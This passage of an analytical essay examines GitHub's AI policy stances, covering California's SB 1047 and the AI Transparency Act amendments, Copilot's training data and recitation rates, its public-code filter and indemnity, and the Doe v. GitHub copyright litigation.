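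Slater proposes that the law match duties to what each party knows and controls, which is a better test than a general exemption. A developer can't supervise strangers who have downloaded its model, but before release it decides what to train the model on, how thoroughly to test it and whether to publish the weights. That is an argument for placing duties on developers of the most capable models, and it fits GitHub's own remarks on staged release better than its preference for regulating systems. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, still leans against such duties. In summer 2026 it signed an open letter, along with Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations, that called for targeted measures on open-weight models rather than sweeping restrictions.

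### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models with training costs above $100 million to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote to Wiener with "deep concerns" about the bill's effect on open source.

McKinley was more guarded when Tech Brew asked her about the bill that September, and did not say whether the governor should sign it. GitHub had held an open discussion in San Francisco to hear from developers and policymakers. She judged laws by whether developers could comply with them. A rule did not have to be easy, she said, "but it needs to be clear". She mentioned compulsory consent banners that don't fit how a system works as an example of what to avoid.

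She also expected "a slew" of similar state bills and, alongside regulation, a shift towards societal resilience. By this she meant teaching people the skills to take part in an AI economy and building AI defences against AI cyberattacks. Her colleagues had made a similar case to NTIA six months earlier. Such defences may help a company facing hackers, but they do little for a schoolgirl whose classmates have made fake nudes of her.

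Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His criticism is close to GitHub's view that lawmakers should regulate systems. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

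GitHub took a firmer position on the California AI Transparency Act, which requires companies that offer AI image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in the output and provide a free tool for checking it. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed the labelling function, it had to revoke the licence. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. In 2026, state senator Josh Becker's bill SB 1000 proposed dropping that threshold, which would extend the Act to small developers who share their models.

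In June 2026 GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla sent lawmakers a joint letter against the revocation rule. In GitHub's announcement, Margaret Tucker wrote that compulsory revocation conflicts with licences designed to last forever, and that the law already binds anyone who modifies and deploys a system. The coalition preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, under which developers only tell downstream users about good documentation practice.

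Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, called this misdirection. He argued in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026) that no widely used generative AI system is truly open source, and that GitHub had not named one that the law would harm. He also noted that permissive licences let a distributor add terms, and that the GPL, which requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms, ends automatically for anyone who violates it.

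Kühn is right that "irrevocable" does not mean unconditional. But a developer who adds a term forbidding certain modifications is no longer offering the software under an open-source licence. His reading of the GPL would also require everyone in the chain to stop distributing the program, which is the kind of disruption the coalition wanted to avoid. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, sided with Kühn because it saw termination as the only way to stop a licensee who strips out the labels.

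SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026, and the text published by CalMatters (2026) gives GitHub much of what it wanted. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules can still terminate the licence within 72 hours, or it can send the licensee a notice instead. The licensee then has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. The law requires more of developers than the EU code does, but it leaves the open-source licence intact and puts the duty to stop in the statute.

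The Act does not require providers to monitor their licensees. That spares volunteers an impossible job, but a person who downloads a model and removes the labels in private is therefore unlikely ever to receive a notice.

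## How does GitHub defend Copilot to the developers whose code trained it?

GitHub argues that Copilot learned from public code, as any programmer is free to do, and seldom reproduces that code. Some of the developers who wrote it have been suing GitHub since November 2022. They lost their main claim in September 2026, but no court has yet decided whether Copilot breaches their licences.

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, using a model that predicts the most likely continuation of what is on the screen. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion in the developers' lawsuit, Miller (2026) repeats the complaint's claim that the training data consisted of billions of lines of public code, including "all available public GitHub repositories".

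Most of the licences on that code let people reuse it on certain conditions. The most common condition is attribution, which means keeping the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence with every copy. The GPL also requires adapted versions to stay under the same terms. Copilot is proprietary, and its suggestions normally come without an author's name or a licence.

### McKinley's assurances and the 2026 terms

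In July 2023 GitHub published McKinley's post *How to responsibly adopt GitHub Copilot with the GitHub Copilot Trust Center*, which launched a set of pages on security, privacy and intellectual property. She wrote it for companies deciding whether to use Copilot. The developers whose code trained Copilot come up only indirectly, in a line about safeguards for "IP and open source concerns".

McKinley wrote that Copilot's suggestions are "not copied and pasted from any code database", because the model predicts what is likely to come next. This describes the mechanism accurately, but if a passage appears thousands of times in the training data, the most likely continuation may be the passage itself. A developer whose function is reproduced this way in someone else's program has little reason to care that it didn't come from a database.

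She also said that on the Business plan, GitHub deleted each prompt (the code and context that Copilot sends to the model) after generating a suggestion, and did not train on the customer's code. People on individual plans could "opt in" to having their code used for training.

That last statement no longer holds. Since 24 April, GitHub has trained on what people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans do in Copilot unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March. The change may have surprised users, since a developer writing in Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot* (2026) recalled that GitHub had until then ruled out training on any plan's data. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers who get Pro free, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*.

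The data includes prompts, the suggestions a user accepts or edits, the code around the cursor and file names. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files, but it may train on the parts Copilot reads while someone works. If a private project isn't owned by an enterprise customer, a member who opts out can apparently still have her code used for training when a colleague who hasn't opted out works on it with Copilot.

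Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, defended the change on GitHub's blog as consistent with "established industry practices". He said that training on Microsoft employees' Copilot sessions had already led programmers to accept more suggestions in several languages. This shows that the data is useful, but it doesn't explain why GitHub should presume an individual's consent when it does not presume a large company's. The opt-out covers only what people do in Copilot, so it doesn't help developers whose public repositories GitHub had already trained on.

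### How often Copilot repeats code

GitHub's most detailed figures come from a 2021 study by Albert Ziegler, a researcher at the company. He searched for long overlaps between the training code and 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub and Microsoft developers during an internal trial. The search flagged 473 suggestions, or about one in a thousand. He then reviewed these by hand and set aside near-duplicates, standard lists and code that most programmers would write in much the same way.

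That left 41 cases of what he called recitation, about one for every ten weeks that a developer used Copilot. Most of the recited passages appear in many repositories. In one empty file, Copilot suggested the text of the GPL.

The study covered one programming language and the staff of two related companies, and it relied on one employee's judgement of what counted as a recitation. Its search for long overlaps also misses short or reworded copies, and GitHub has since replaced the model. Even at the low rate Ziegler found, a million weekly Copilot users would receive about 100,000 recitations a week.

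In 2023 GitHub estimated that fewer than 1% of suggestions would match public code, according to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*. GitHub almost never saw matches inside an existing application, but saw them "far more often" in an empty or nearly empty file. Programmers now ask AI agents to write whole programs from scratch, which may make starting from empty or nearly empty files more common, although an agent soon has its own earlier code as context.

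### The filter, code referencing and the indemnity

Since 2022, customers have been able to block suggestions that match public code. Salva explains in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, a guide for business customers, that the filter breaks a suggestion into lexemes, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as a name or a bracket, and compares them with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. If 65 or more lexemes match (about 150 characters), Copilot withholds the suggestion. The filter doesn't block shorter matches or code copied from a project not on GitHub.

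Blocking also hides code that a programmer might want to use and credit. In 2023 GitHub therefore began testing code referencing, which shows programmers the matching code, the repositories that contain it and their licences, so they can decide whether to use the suggestion. The tool looks for similar text after the model has produced a suggestion, so a match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that repository.

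In September 2023 Microsoft also promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the built-in filters and were not trying to produce infringing material. According to Salva's guide, this protection for GitHub Copilot covers only Business and Enterprise customers who set the filter to "Block", and only suggestions they have not modified. Programmers routinely modify suggestions, so the last condition could exclude much ordinary use.

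Suppose an engineer at the recruitment company asks Copilot for a function that finds overlapping employment dates in a CV. Copilot generates thirty lines that match a function in a volunteer's GPL project. The company sells its program without giving customers the source code, which the GPL would require if the program contained that function.

| Plan and setting | What the engineer sees | Who pays if the volunteer sues and wins |
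|---|---|---|
| Business, filter on "Block" | Nothing, because Copilot withholds the match | No claim arises from this suggestion |
| Business, filter on "Block", but only 40 lexemes match | The suggestion, without a warning | Microsoft or GitHub, if the engineer left the code unchanged |
| Business, matches allowed, with code referencing | The suggestion, the repository and its GPL licence | The company |
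| Individual plan, matches allowed | The suggestion, with the source if referencing is available | The company or the engineer |

The volunteer might not win, because copyright protects short, functional code weakly and a court could find the function too ordinary to infringe. If she won, a court might order the company to stop selling the program until it replaced the function. An indemnity that covers legal costs and damages would not make up for the lost sales.

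The conditions also discourage companies from crediting the volunteer, because a company must allow matches in order to see them, and doing so gives up the indemnity. Choosing "Block" protects the company and keeps her code out of its product, but it gives her neither credit nor a say in the training.

### Doe v. GitHub

Two anonymous programmers filed the first complaint on 3 November 2022, and three more joined later, as the plaintiffs' lawyers record in GitHub Copilot Litigation's *Case updates*. They sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had built the underlying model, for "software piracy on an unprecedented scale". But they did not allege copyright infringement, as Poritz pointed out in *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders*. One likely reason is that American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source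 programmers do.

They relied mainly on two other arguments. They treated the open-source licences as contracts and argued that the companies had breached them. They also relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, when the remover has reason to know that this will help someone infringe.

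In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar let both arguments proceed. He dismissed other claims, including fraud, negligence and unfair competition, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, and he permanently rejected a conspiracy claim, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. At that point the plaintiffs could seek a court order against Copilot but not damages, because they had not shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code.

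They then added examples of Copilot doing so. Because of these examples, Tigar accepted in January 2024 that they could seek damages. But the examples were variations on the originals, which weakened their DMCA claim because Tigar held that section 1202(b) covers only identical copies. In summer 2024 he permanently dismissed that claim, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reported, and kept the contract claims. That September he allowed an early appeal and paused the rest of the case.

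On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that the law does not require an identical copy (*Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025*, 2025). The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported them. One of these associations, STM, which represents academic publishers, warned that texts are easy to alter slightly. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that often opposes large technology companies, sided with GitHub and argued that Congress had not created a general right to attribution.

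At the February 2026 hearing, OpenAI's lawyer Lisa Blatt told the judges that removal means tampering with information on an existing work, according to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*. She argued that a company that "simply fails to add" the information to its own product has not removed it.

The court largely agreed on 16 September 2026. Miller, writing for three judges, held that the programmers had a right to sue, which GitHub had disputed, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But he also held that Copilot does not remove the information, because it creates new works that never contained it. On this reasoning, a person who photocopies a page and cuts off the author's name may break this part of the law, but a person who writes out a very similar page from memory without the name does not.

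The ruling is narrower than its supporters' headlines suggest. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for programmers, but the plaintiffs who lost were also programmers. CCIA, a technology industry group, had also supported GitHub, and its article *Doe v. Github* (2026) concedes that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. Close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed the information from a copy, and the ruling does not excuse code that infringes copyright.

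The court also did not decide whether the companies had removed names and licences while preparing the training data, because the plaintiffs had raised that theory too late. The theory may still succeed elsewhere. On 4 December 2026, a federal appeals court in New York revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which had accused OpenAI of stripping such information from articles it used for training (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

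The two contract claims against GitHub were not part of the appeal and remain before Tigar, who had paused them only until the appeal ended. These claims come closest to the complaint of many open-source authors, who allowed reuse on conditions and believe GitHub ignored those conditions.

### Learning from code and copying it

GitHub and Microsoft gave their fullest reply to that complaint in court, in the *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025). They argued that if anyone is free to learn from open-source software and build on it, an AI model must be too. They also said the plaintiffs had got Copilot to produce only short variations of their code, and only by typing in that code verbatim, which no ordinary user would do.

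The point about typing is a good answer to these five plaintiffs, whose code may be obscure, but a weaker one to developers of popular code, which Copilot is more likely to repeat. The argument about learning is correct but incomplete. A person who studies a GPL program and then writes her own has no obligation to its author, but open-source licences attach conditions to copying, and the brief's account of the licences omits those conditions, which are the part in dispute.

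GitHub can reply that training is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If so, the licence conditions never apply to training. The Software Freedom Conservancy, whose Bradley Kühn later opposed GitHub in California, raised an objection in 2022, when it urged developers to leave the platform. It asked why GitHub had not trained Copilot on the source code of Windows and Office if training on any code is lawful whatever its licence. It also asked for a list of the repositories and licences in the training set, and said GitHub had not answered.

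A reasonable answer would be that the Windows source code is secret and that a model trained on it might reveal parts of it. But that would concede that models can reproduce code they were trained on, which is what the developers fear. GitHub's recent use of Microsoft employees' Copilot sessions partly answers the objection, because those sessions presumably include proprietary code, but it is still much less than handing over the Windows source code.

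### Is GitHub inconsistent?

GitHub asks lawmakers to protect open-source authors while some of those authors are suing it. Someone can consistently hold that volunteers should not have to file risk assessments and that training on their code is lawful, because McKinley's rule concerns who must answer for an AI product. GitHub has said that it would itself comply with AI law as a company that builds applications. On its trust page, it says that it follows Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and has completed an impact assessment for its AI products. The standard's six principles include transparency and fairness, but none specifically covers credit for the people whose work trained a product.

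The charge is stronger on licences. In the dispute over the California AI Transparency Act, GitHub treated open-source licence terms as something the state should not disturb. In the Copilot case, it relies on the freedom those licences grant and gives little weight to the attribution they require in return. Both positions may be legally correct, but a developer could fairly conclude that GitHub defends her licence most firmly when its terms suit GitHub.

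McKinley's broad use of "developer" obscures some of this tension. In 2024 she told Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, that any AI regulation in Australia should be "pro-developer". "Developer" covers both the volunteer who wrote the GPL function and the engineer who pays for Copilot. They have similar interests when a law threatens to burden everyone who publishes code, but their interests differ when Copilot offers the engineer the volunteer's function without attribution.

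GitHub's rule that companies should take responsibility for the components they use also applies to GitHub, which built Copilot with other people's code. GitHub accepts part of that responsibility through its indemnity, but only towards business customers and under the indemnity's conditions. It could accept more by showing matches and their licences by default on every plan, and by extending the indemnity to customers who allow matches and comply with the licences.
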